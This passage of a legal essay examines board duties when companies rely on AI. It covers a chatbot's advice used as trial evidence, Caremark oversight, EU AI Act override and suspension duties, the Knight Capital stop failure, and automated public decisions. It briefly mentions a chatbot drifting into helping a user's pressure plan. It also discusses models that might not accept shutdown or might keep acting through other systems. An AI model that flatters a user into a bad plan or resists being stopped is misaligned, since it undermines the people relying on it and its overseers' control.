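The court gave Gill his job back, with full authority over the studio and over when to release the game. According to Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, the court also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the time Gill had been out of office. It left damages for a second phase.

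Bell cites the case as an example of AI's "sycophantic agreement", but ChatGPT's first answer matched Park's warning. The problem began when Kim stopped asking whether Krafton could avoid the earnout and started asking how to pressure the studio. A system that gives sound advice at first may still help with a bad plan if the user persists, and a board that sees only the final document will not know about the earlier warning.

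### How the chats became evidence

In American lawsuits, each side has to give the other its relevant documents before trial, and these can include conversations with a chatbot. Kim had sent ChatGPT's plan to Krafton's head of strategy. He had also told Park on the company's Slack that ChatGPT was now answering that the earnout would be hard to cancel. The plan and the Slack messages both became trial exhibits.

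Kim admitted in court that he had deleted some relevant ChatGPT conversations, including the one about cancelling the earnout. The deletion could not hide ChatGPT's answer, because the Slack message had survived. Dhanawade and colleagues warn that the deletions could also matter in the damages phase.

The records helped to prove Krafton's motive. Krafton had said it dismissed the three to protect the game, but the chats and messages showed it was trying to escape the earnout or seize the studio. Conversations with a lawyer are often privileged, meaning the other side cannot see them. Dhanawade and colleagues caution that conversations with a chatbot may not be protected in this way.

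AI note-taking tools create a similar problem. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don't Match* (2026) discusses a Delaware judgment of 28 August in a case where AI transcripts of board meetings differed from the official minutes. Minutes normally give only the main points and reasons, so a transcript can provide a second account of the meeting that includes jokes, half-formed ideas and words the software misheard.

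Bell worries that directors will speak less freely if they know a system is transcribing them, which is a good reason not to transcribe sensitive meetings. Boards still have reason to keep a record of AI advice, because directors who relied on a recommendation may later have to show what they asked, what they checked and why they agreed. A paragraph in the minutes can cover this without a transcript.

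Bell suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they have used AI in a report or recommendation. Managers would also explain how they obtained the information, what they did to verify it, and whether they consider it reliable. For the $80 million supplier, this disclosure would show whether the finance chief had opened the order book or only forwarded a file.

### Can good paperwork hide a lack of judgement?

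Montagnani and Passador fear that documentation rules will make this problem worse. The EU's AI Act requires companies to manage the risks of certain AI systems, keep records and arrange human supervision. Although the Act does not regulate boards directly, the two scholars expect these requirements to influence what courts look for when directors defend a decision. Directors could then produce a complete file of assessments and approvals without having thought about the decision. Montagnani and Passador call such exercises "rituals of verification", a phrase from the accounting scholar Michael Power.

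Montagnani and Passador argue that courts defer to directors under the business judgment rule because directors know the business better than judges do and have weighed the risks themselves. If the directors only approved what an opaque system recommended, the court has no human judgement to respect. Montagnani and Passador would keep the rule for boards that use AI to inform their judgement, but they think courts should not extend it to boards that use AI to replace it.

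The diagnosis is convincing. The proposed remedy is for boards to keep audit trails, have procedures for strange outputs and record their disagreements with AI recommendations, but a board could do all of that mechanically too. It might even reject one recommendation in ten just to look independent.

Questioning the directors would be a better test of whether they exercised judgement than reading their records. A director who can explain in a few sentences why the supplier was worth $70 million and not $90 million has probably exercised judgement, but one who can only point to a signed checklist probably has not. Records are still useful as evidence of that judgement, because memories fade and a case may reach trial years later, but a court should not accept them in place of it.

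King V is a voluntary governance code that the Institute of Directors in South Africa published in October 2025. It makes an organisation's governing body accountable for how the organisation uses technology, including AI. In a company, the governing body is the board, so the board cannot blame an AI system for a decision that the directors adopted.

A voluntary code cannot give directors a legal defence, however. In South Africa, that defence comes from section 76 of the Companies Act 2008, which protects directors who reasonably rely on employees, professional advisers and board committees. Like section 141(e), it was written with human advisers in mind, so a director who wants protection has good reason to have a competent person review the system's recommendations and advise the board.

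### Could it become careless to ignore AI?

Some scholars think directors may eventually have a duty to use AI. Patrick O'Malley, whose work Bell quotes at length, argues that the business judgment rule has always required directors to be informed, and that AI makes far more information available. Courts may therefore come to ask whether a board used every AI tool that could have added value. Möslein suggests that the duty to act on an informed basis could become a duty to obtain AI predictions. Montagnani and Passador add that once AI is part of an industry's normal standards for analysing risk, failing to adopt it could itself be a breach.

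Bell thinks some versions of this idea go too far. Boards often have to decide quickly, and he would ask whether they had enough reliable information to make an informed decision. He rejects any requirement to search the entire "universe" of data available online. But he accepts that directors may increasingly benefit from consulting AI when a decision depends on analysing large volumes of data.

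Bell's approach is better for now. To show that careful directors would have used AI, a shareholder would need evidence that other boards do so. AICD cites Canadian research in which 86% of directors said AI was not yet part of their regular strategy deliberations. The shareholder would also have to show that the system would have found the problem, which is easier for some tasks than others. A board that bought a company without searching its 40,000 contracts for a change-of-control clause might struggle to defend itself once such searches became cheap and routine. A shareholder would have a weak case against a board for never asking a chatbot about its strategy.

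Directors already take a greater risk by ignoring a specific warning from an AI system than by never consulting one. Suppose the system tells the manufacturer's board that the supplier's largest customer has given notice to leave. The directors do not have to believe it, as the system may have invented the notice. But under the principles that Justice Lee set out, directors must enquire when they learn of something that would make a prudent director suspicious, and those principles do not require the information to come from a human.

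One telephone call to the supplier would show whether the warning is correct. If the directors do not make it and the customer leaves, they will have trouble arguing that they were entitled to ignore the warning because it came from software, particularly if they had followed the same system's advice on other purchases. A board can reject an AI recommendation for any sensible business reason, but it should be much slower to dismiss a factual warning that somebody could check in ten minutes. The directors' separate duty of oversight governs how far they must go in looking for such warnings.

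## When must a board supervise, stop or overrule an AI system?

Company law in Delaware, Britain and Australia contains no general duty to overrule an AI system. Any such duty has to come from directors' ordinary duties of care and oversight, or from rules for particular systems and industries. The ordinary duties apply to every company but leave directors wide discretion. These specific rules are more precise, and a few explicitly require a company to stop using a system.

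In Britain and Australia, directors who carelessly fail to act on a warning can be liable under the ordinary duty of care. Many Delaware companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, so their shareholders usually have to prove bad faith to win damages for a failure to supervise.

### Two ways to fail at oversight

The duty of oversight comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Directors can breach it by making no effort to set up a system that reports problems to the board, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings. The law firm Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that in either case shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs or disregarded red flags.

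The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty stricter for a company's most important risks. Blue Bell, one of the largest American ice cream makers, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. It recalled all its products, shut every plant and laid off over a third of its workers. A shareholder alleged that inspectors had been finding problems at the plants since 2009, and that the company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about the tests, but according to the complaint, the board first discussed the problem in February 2015, two days after a recall had begun.

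The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals and outside audits, that the government regularly inspected its plants, and that managers reported to the board on "operational issues". The court was not persuaded, because the manuals and inspections showed only that managers were following some of the rules, and managers mention operations at almost every company board meeting. Blue Bell's board did hear some good news, such as an audit that "went well", but it had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule that managers must report on it.

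Directors have wide freedom to design their reporting systems, but they must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's "central compliance risks" at board level. For a company that sold only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical". The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it assumed the allegations were true and did not find that anyone had acted in bad faith.

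By this standard, the importance of an AI system depends on what the company uses it for, so a simple system may matter more than a sophisticated one. A hospital's board can leave a parking chatbot to the managers, but it should receive regular reports on software that calculates drug doses. Senior managers can be liable too. In a later case, the Delaware Court of Chancery let a claim go ahead against the directors and two officers of Teligent, which allegedly had no structure for reporting on its compliance with US Food and Drug Administration rules.

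### Three quarterly reports

Suppose a Delaware company runs an online pharmacy, and an AI system checks 100,000 prescriptions a quarter for dangerous drug combinations. Each quarter, pharmacists re-check a random sample of 2,000 and count the dangerous prescriptions the system cleared.

| Quarter | Dangerous prescriptions cleared, in a sample of 2,000 | Error rate | Estimate for all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
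| First | 4 | 0.2% | 200 |
| Second | 10 | 0.5% | 500 |
| Third | 24 | 1.2% | 1,200 |

If the pharmacists send these figures to the head of operations and the board never hears about them, the directors are in much the same position as Blue Bell's, because patient safety is central to a pharmacy and nobody at board level is monitoring it. A staff manual, a pharmacy licence and the supplier's performance dashboard would not help the directors. They would have been in breach even in the first quarter, when the error rate was low, because they had never tried to find out what it was.

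Suppose the board receives the figures every quarter. The first report requires no action, since every method of checking misses something, and tired pharmacists might miss more than 4 in 2,000. After the second report, the directors should ask questions. The rise from 4 to 10 could be chance in samples of this size, but patients may be in danger, so a careful board would order a larger sample at once rather than wait for the next report. Directors who only accept an assurance that the supplier is investigating may have been careless, but they have not acted in bad faith, because they responded to the warning.

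The third figure is almost certainly not due to chance. Suppose the chief pharmacist adds that the supplier's repair has failed and that two patients are in hospital. If the directors note the report and move on to the next item, a court could infer that they knew about a serious danger and chose to do nothing, which is bad faith.

Whether directors have breached their duty depends on what they knew and whether they made a real attempt to deal with it, not on a particular error rate. Directors who order pharmacists to re-check every prescription for patients over 65 have responded, even if younger patients later turn out to have been in more danger. Directors also breach their duty if they have a reporting system but never open the reports, because they are not monitoring it.

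The duty of oversight therefore requires directors to make a genuine response to a warning, but they do not always have to stop the system. Stopping it is probably the only acceptable response when they know that every alternative would leave the company breaking the law. Delaware does not let directors knowingly break the law for profit, so they could not keep an illegal system running to meet a sales target.

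### Why these claims seldom succeed

The judge in *Caremark* called failure of oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. Most companies have some kind of reporting system, and courts do not ask whether it worked well. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight shows a lack of good faith. The company had paid $50 million in fines because bank employees failed to comply with an anti-money-laundering law. The claim still failed, because the board had set up a compliance programme and received periodic reports on it.

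*Marchand* lists other failed claims against directors. Courts dismissed one against General Motors' directors, even though customers had died, because the shareholders were in effect arguing that GM should have had a better reporting system. They also dismissed a claim against Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions on subprime mortgages. Another claim failed in a case where managers had deliberately hidden the problem from the audit committee.

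Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf only after showing that too many directors could not decide impartially. For a related claim against two Blue Bell managers, the shareholder had to show this for eight directors, and the trial judge found only seven. The Supreme Court added an eighth, a former finance chief who owed his career to the family that ran the company.

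Plaintiffs often combine the arguments. Morris James' *Delaware Business Litigation Report* summarises a 2022 lawsuit over a fatal gas pipeline explosion, in which shareholders alleged both that the board had no system for monitoring pipeline safety and that it had ignored red flags. When the minutes do not mention a danger, shareholders may not know at first whether the directors were uninformed or indifferent, so it makes sense to allege both.

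A board can protect itself from most of these claims with little effort. If a risk committee receives a quarterly report on the company's important AI systems, shareholders will struggle to show that the board had no reporting system, even if the report is poor. Directors therefore risk liability mainly for failing to monitor at all, rather than for monitoring badly. This leniency is reasonable because nobody can know about every fault in a large company, and few people would become directors if they were personally liable for all of them. But the duty does little to protect the pharmacy's patients, particularly as any damages would go to the company.

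### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or sift job applications. It divides these requirements between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the rule, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

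- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

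Article 14 concerns what people can do to the system, and it does not release the company from contracts it has already made.

Article 14 also does not specify when to press the stop button. The deployer's duties under the European Commission's *Article 26* go further. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and it must monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must promptly tell the provider or distributor and the regulator, and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them.

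The duty to suspend is the closest thing in the Act to a duty to override. It applies much sooner than Delaware's duty of oversight, and a company can breach it without acting in bad faith. If a high-risk system had produced the pharmacy's three reports, the deployer would almost certainly have had to suspend it after the third, and arguably after the second.

Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. This concession mentions only monitoring, so a bank should not assume that it also removes the duty to suspend a dangerous system.

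These duties fall on the company, and Articles 14 and 26 do not mention its board. But directors have to make a good-faith effort to see that the company obeys the law. For a Delaware corporation that lends to Europeans, breaching the AI Act could be one of the central risks that *Marchand* requires the board to monitor.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as lending or hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

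Some systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design does not change significantly. A bank could therefore still install a scoring system in 2029 that was never required to have a stop button.

### Knight Capital and the cost of a slow stop

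A right to stop a system is of little use if nobody exercises it in time. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, describes such a failure on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The software was conventional code rather than AI, but it made binding decisions faster than anyone could review them.

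Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that sends orders to stock exchanges. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting meant to switch on the new code switched on Power Peg there instead. A change Knight made in 2005 and never tested had left Power Peg unable to detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

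Knight lost over $460 million, an average of at least $10.2 million a minute. The average is only a rough guide, since the final loss depended on what Knight could get for the billions of dollars of shares it had bought and sold by mistake. At that rate, stopping ten minutes earlier would have saved about $100 million.

The staff had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent them 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But exceeding the limit did not trigger anything, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit.

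Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. Someone at Knight surely had the authority to disconnect the router, but the SEC found that the technology staff had no clear guidance on when to do it.

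Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that desk's system without broadly considering whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems. A board that hears about a small AI failure should also ask about the company's other systems.

### Rules for shutting off trading algorithms

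Knight had broken the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they are duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

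The SEC also criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when the router itself behaved abnormally. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* includes such a control among the lessons for other brokers. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

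The American rule relies mainly on automatic limits, which makes sense given the speed of trading. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second, before any human could have reacted. Knight already had the necessary technology and used it elsewhere in the firm to shut down certain strategies automatically if they lost too much money. EU rules on algorithmic trading also require an emergency stop that lets a firm immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders.

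### Designing an override procedure

The time available to stop a system is roughly the loss a company can bear divided by the rate at which losses build up. A firm that could survive a $50 million loss would have had about five minutes at Knight's average rate of loss. By the third quarter, the pharmacy's system is clearing about 13 dangerous prescriptions a day. A pharmacist therefore has time to decide whether to stop it, but the company cannot wait for the next board meeting.

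The board's job is to approve the procedure in advance and check that it works. The table shows one possible procedure for the pharmacy and one for the manufacturer's treasury system, which places up to $30 million a day with approved banks.

| | Treasury system | Prescription checker |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop it | Anyone on the treasury staff | Any pharmacist on duty |
| Trigger | An attempt to exceed a limit, or bad news about an approved bank | Ten dangerous prescriptions in a sample, or one injured patient |
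| Speed | Software blocks a forbidden deposit before the money leaves; staff stop other deposits within the hour | Within minutes of the trigger |
| Replacement | Cash stays in the current account and a trained employee places urgent deposits | Pharmacists check prescriptions by hand, most urgent first |
| Who may restart it | The finance chief, once someone outside the treasury has confirmed the cause | The chief pharmacist and a second pharmacist, after a clean test |
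| Log | Every deposit, blocked attempt, stop and restart, with names and times | Every check, override, stop and restart, with the software version |

Stopping should be easier than restarting. An unnecessary stop costs the manufacturer a few hours' interest, whereas a delay in stopping could cost it a $10 million deposit in a failing bank. Junior staff therefore need permission to stop the system without asking, and a promise that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake. There is usually time to involve a second person in a restart. Knight did not have a second person check the installation of its new code, and the SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the disaster.

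Staff should also stop a faulty system before diagnosing the fault. Knight's engineers tried to repair their system before stopping it, and made things worse. An exception is a system that is dangerous to switch off, which is why Article 14 refers to a safe state. If the pharmacy's system simply stopped processing prescriptions, some patients would go without insulin.

The replacement is often the most expensive part. The pharmacy handles about 1,100 prescriptions a day. If a pharmacist needs three minutes to check each one by hand, the work takes 55 hours a day, which requires seven pharmacists on eight-hour shifts. If the company has kept only two, its managers will be under great pressure to leave a faulty system running. A board that wants a usable override has to pay for spare staff, arrange help from another pharmacy or accept turning some customers away.

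Setting a trigger involves a similar compromise. Stopping the system after five dangerous prescriptions would catch a problem sooner than waiting for ten, but it would also more often stop a system that is working properly, and staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore them. The board can review how often staff stopped the system and whether they were right to.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs under Article 26 is too short for a company that expects to defend its decisions. The Blue Bell shareholder filed his complaint in August 2017 and relied on board minutes from January 2014. Records should also cover decisions not to stop a system, with a sentence giving the reason, because a court will want to know what people thought at the time.

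### Should the control be inside the model?

An override procedure works only if the system actually stops. A company could simply disconnect older software, but an AI agent that can use many company systems might keep working through the others if it is cut off from one. Microsoft has recently addressed this problem in two ways.

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own AI models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide their development from 2027. The draft requires models to accept shutdown. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called it "a constitution of sorts" for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). This is a third meaning of "constitution", since the code is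 neither a company constitution nor a state constitution. Publishing it does not in itself give customers a right to sue if a model refuses to stop.

Less than a month later, Microsoft's chief executive made a different argument. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) proposes that companies treat AI models like powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or be compromised even if they are not malicious. A company would give each model an identity and limited privileges, and log the model's actions. Nadella insists that the controls on a model's access and actions be outside the model, so that it cannot tamper with them. He supports using models to test one another, but warns that a company relying on this could end up with "nested black boxes".

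Nadella's proposal has seven rules, according to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). Besides the brake, they include tamper-proof logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'*.

The two approaches are compatible, but a board should rely mainly on outside controls because it can test them. Its staff can cancel the treasury system's access to the bank accounts and see whether deposits stop. They cannot easily test whether a model would accept shutdown in every situation, and training may not produce the behaviour that the code requires. Knight's router ran for 45 minutes even though it had no tendency to resist shutdown. A model that reliably accepts shutdown is still valuable as a second safeguard, especially if it has access to so many systems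 that staff might forget to cut one off.

Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so Nadella's advice also suits its business. But the advice is consistent with the law. He writes that a company using a model remains responsible despite the model provider's assurances, and Article 26 likewise gives deployers their own duties.

Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, connects it to the delegations register, the list many organisations keep of who may approve what. He points out that an analyst does not get signing rights over the treasury account just for being brilliant, and suggests listing every AI agent on the register too. The manufacturer's entry for its treasury system would state the system's limits and name the people who can revoke its authority. It should also record the date of the last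 practice stop and how many minutes it took.

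## What limits do state constitutions and public law place on automated decisions?

A public body such as a welfare agency may do only what the law authorises, so it needs a legal basis for letting software make decisions, however well the software works. In many countries this principle comes from the state constitution. A private company does not need such authorisation, so a bank may use software to refuse loans as long as it obeys the law, including data protection and discrimination law.

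### What does a public body need before it automates?

An agency needs a legal power to make a decision, and the official who is given that power must be the one who uses it. Usually the agency must also give the people affected reasons and a chance to present their case. Automated decisions can breach any of these requirements. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used software to calculate welfare debts in a way that had no legal basis.

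When a statute gives a power to a minister, only the minister may use it unless the law allows delegation. English courts have long let civil servants decide in a minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for their decisions. It is less clear whether a minister can act through software in the same way, so some legislatures have allowed it by statute. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act treats certain computer decisions as the minister's own.

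Germany is stricter. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for evaluation. Under that Act, software could calculate a fee from a fixed table, but it could not decide whether hardship justifies waiving the fee.

Public bodies that have discretion must be willing to use it. In English law, an agency can have a policy for ordinary cases, but it has to listen to anyone with a good reason for an exception. Suppose a housing office rejects every applicant who has fallen behind on rent in the past three years. One applicant missed two payments because her employer went bankrupt. She must be able to explain this to someone who can depart from the policy, and an online form with no space for an explanation makes that impossible. A private landlord could generally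 apply the same policy without exceptions.

### Pintarich and the letter nobody decided to send

If the law gives a power to a human official, a court may have to determine whether that official made a decision. The leading Australian case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), about a man who owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered details into a template system, which produced a letter dated 8 December 2014. In it, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by the end of January, which it described as including estimated interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

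He argued that the letter was a decision to waive the rest of the interest and that the tax office could not reverse it. The Full Court of the Federal Court disagreed by two judges to one. In the majority's view, a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had never considered whether to waive the interest and so had not reached a conclusion.

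Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that automation was changing what it means to make a decision, and that the law had to change with it. Anyone who received this letter would have believed that the tax office had made a decision.

The majority's approach puts the risk of a computer error on the citizen. Contract law usually puts that risk on the party using the software, as the Singapore court did when it held the Quoine exchange to trades its software had made. The majority's approach also means that if a system refuses something with no official involved, the person may have nothing to appeal against, because there is no decision without a human mental process. The judges did not have to decide such a case, and a provision like section 495A avoids the problem by declaring whose decision it is.

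### Due process in the United States

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. It binds state and local government, including public school districts, but not private companies. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much process someone is due by weighing three things: what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost.

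*State v. Loomis* (2016) tested this in a criminal case. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him as a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, so Loomis argued that he could not check whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information.

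The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But the court restricted future use. Judges may not use COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Reports that contain a score must include a warning that the method is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that studies had raised doubts about its treatment of minority offenders.

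The court's first reason is weak because Loomis could confirm that COMPAS had recorded his age correctly, but not how much his age had counted against him. Similarly, a judge who reads the warnings learns to be cautious about the score, but not how cautious to be.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim over their performance scores to go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims. The district scored teachers with EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and wanted to dismiss those with low scores. SAS kept the method secret, so teachers could not reproduce their own scores.

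The judge noted that a score could be wrong because of anything from a typing error to a fault in the code, and the district did not check. It also would not correct a mistake promptly. Each teacher's score depended on the others', so fixing one meant rerunning the whole analysis and perhaps changing everyone's results.

The judge thought that if an agency cannot give people due process while using a secret algorithm, it should stop using the algorithm for those decisions. SAS would not have to publish its code. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

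The two rulings are fairly easy to reconcile. The judge in Loomis gave his own reasons, which an appeal court could review, while a Houston teacher could lose her job largely because of her score. However, the Houston judge decided only that the teachers had a case worth trying, and the case settled before trial.

### How much may American agencies automate?

The best-known permissive answer is *Regulating by Robot* (2017), in which Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that agencies can use machine learning widely under existing US law, including for some decisions that no human reviews.

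The rule against delegation may be one obstacle to automated decisions. Congress may delegate power only with an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and courts are especially suspicious of delegation to private parties, who may use the power for their own benefit. Coglianese and Lehr replied that an algorithm has no interests of its own, and that someone has to give it a goal in mathematical form, which is more precise than the wording of most statutes.

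They thought agencies could also meet due process requirements, because *Mathews* is partly about the risk of error, and an agency can measure a system's errors and compare them with those of its staff. They argued that an agency can be transparent by explaining what goal it set, what data it used and how it tested the system, without explaining every prediction. Their argument depends on officials choosing the goals and agencies employing people who understand the tools.

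Critics doubt that agencies work this way. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron described how programmers for Colorado's benefits system mistranslated more than 900 welfare rules into code. The system applied these incorrect rules to claimants, though no legislator or senior official had chosen them. Ryan Calo and Citron argued in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that legislatures give agencies broad powers because agencies have expertise and can respond to unusual cases. An agency that buys a system it does not understand loses much of the justification for those powers.

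Coglianese and Lehr are probably right that the US Constitution contains no general ban on automated public decisions. Their argument about delegation is weaker, because even if an algorithm has no interests, its supplier does. When a statute requires an agency to be "fair", someone must also choose a numerical measure of fairness, which is a political choice even when an engineer makes it.

Their treatment of error rates should also account for the mistakes a hearing would correct. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a year. Its clerks get 500 wrong, and a system would get 300 wrong. On those figures the agency should prefer the system. But *Mathews* also requires a court to consider what an extra safeguard would add. If hearings would correct 200 of the system's 300 mistakes, the court should compare the system alone with the system plus hearings, which would leave 100 mistakes.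 A lower average error rate doesn't help the people whose claims the system gets wrong, such as the claimants whom Michigan's MiDAS system falsely accused of fraud.

### Article 22 and the companies it binds

European data protection law goes further than due process by covering companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule against wholly automated decisions, is worded as a right that people have to claim, but the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects.

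Its exceptions for contracts, consent and authorising laws come with conditions. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. An authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 22 can still apply to a company that employs someone to approve every output. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider the relevant data. An agency whose system satisfies Article 22 still needs a legal power to make the decision.

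### How a score became a decision

In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice had to decide whether Article 22 applied to a credit agency that calculated scores but did not itself refuse loans. The claimant, OQ, had asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the authority, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice.

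The Court of Justice divided Article 22 into three conditions. First, there had to be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a debt. Second, the decision had to be solely automated. It was, because SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, which means using personal data to predict something about a person. Third, the decision had to affect OQ significantly, which it did because the lender relied heavily on the score.

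The strongest part of the reasoning is that two companies could otherwise have avoided Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could ask the bank to explain it, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but it would have had no duty to explain because it would not have made the decision.

The ruling still allowed credit scoring, but SCHUFA had to qualify for one of the exceptions. The obvious candidate was a German statute on scoring, but the judges seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR and left the Wiesbaden court to examine the question.

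The same reasoning could apply to other suppliers. If a company rents software that ranks job applicants and its managers interview only the top ten, the supplier may be making automated decisions about the other applicants.

### What counts as an explanation?

OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The GDPR entitles people who face such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

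The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. They suggested that a company might explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. In the loan example, the bank might tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had earned 2,600 euros a month instead of 2,200.

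This kind of explanation is useful because the applicant can act on it. If she does earn 2,600 euros, she has found the mistake. But the explanation will not necessarily reveal that the system is unfair. She might learn that a different postcode would have got her the loan, but not why the lender thinks postcodes matter.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The Court of Justice held that a company with a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically bar access whenever a trade secret is involved. This approach seems better than the one in Wisconsin, where Loomis had to accept a score that neither he nor the judge could examine. It also gives an agency an alternative to dropping the system, as Houston did, but it requires a regulator that can understand the information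 it receives.

### Britain relaxes the rule, and the EU considers it

After leaving the EU, the UK kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. British organisations may now make significant decisions automatically on any ordinary legal ground for using personal data, with a few exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions still largely apply to sensitive data.

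The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A London bank can automate loan refusals without showing that a contract requires it or that the applicant consented, whereas a Frankfurt bank must meet one of the EU's exceptions. The London applicant's protection depends mainly on what she does after the refusal, so the law gives less protection to people who do not know their rights or have no time to complain.

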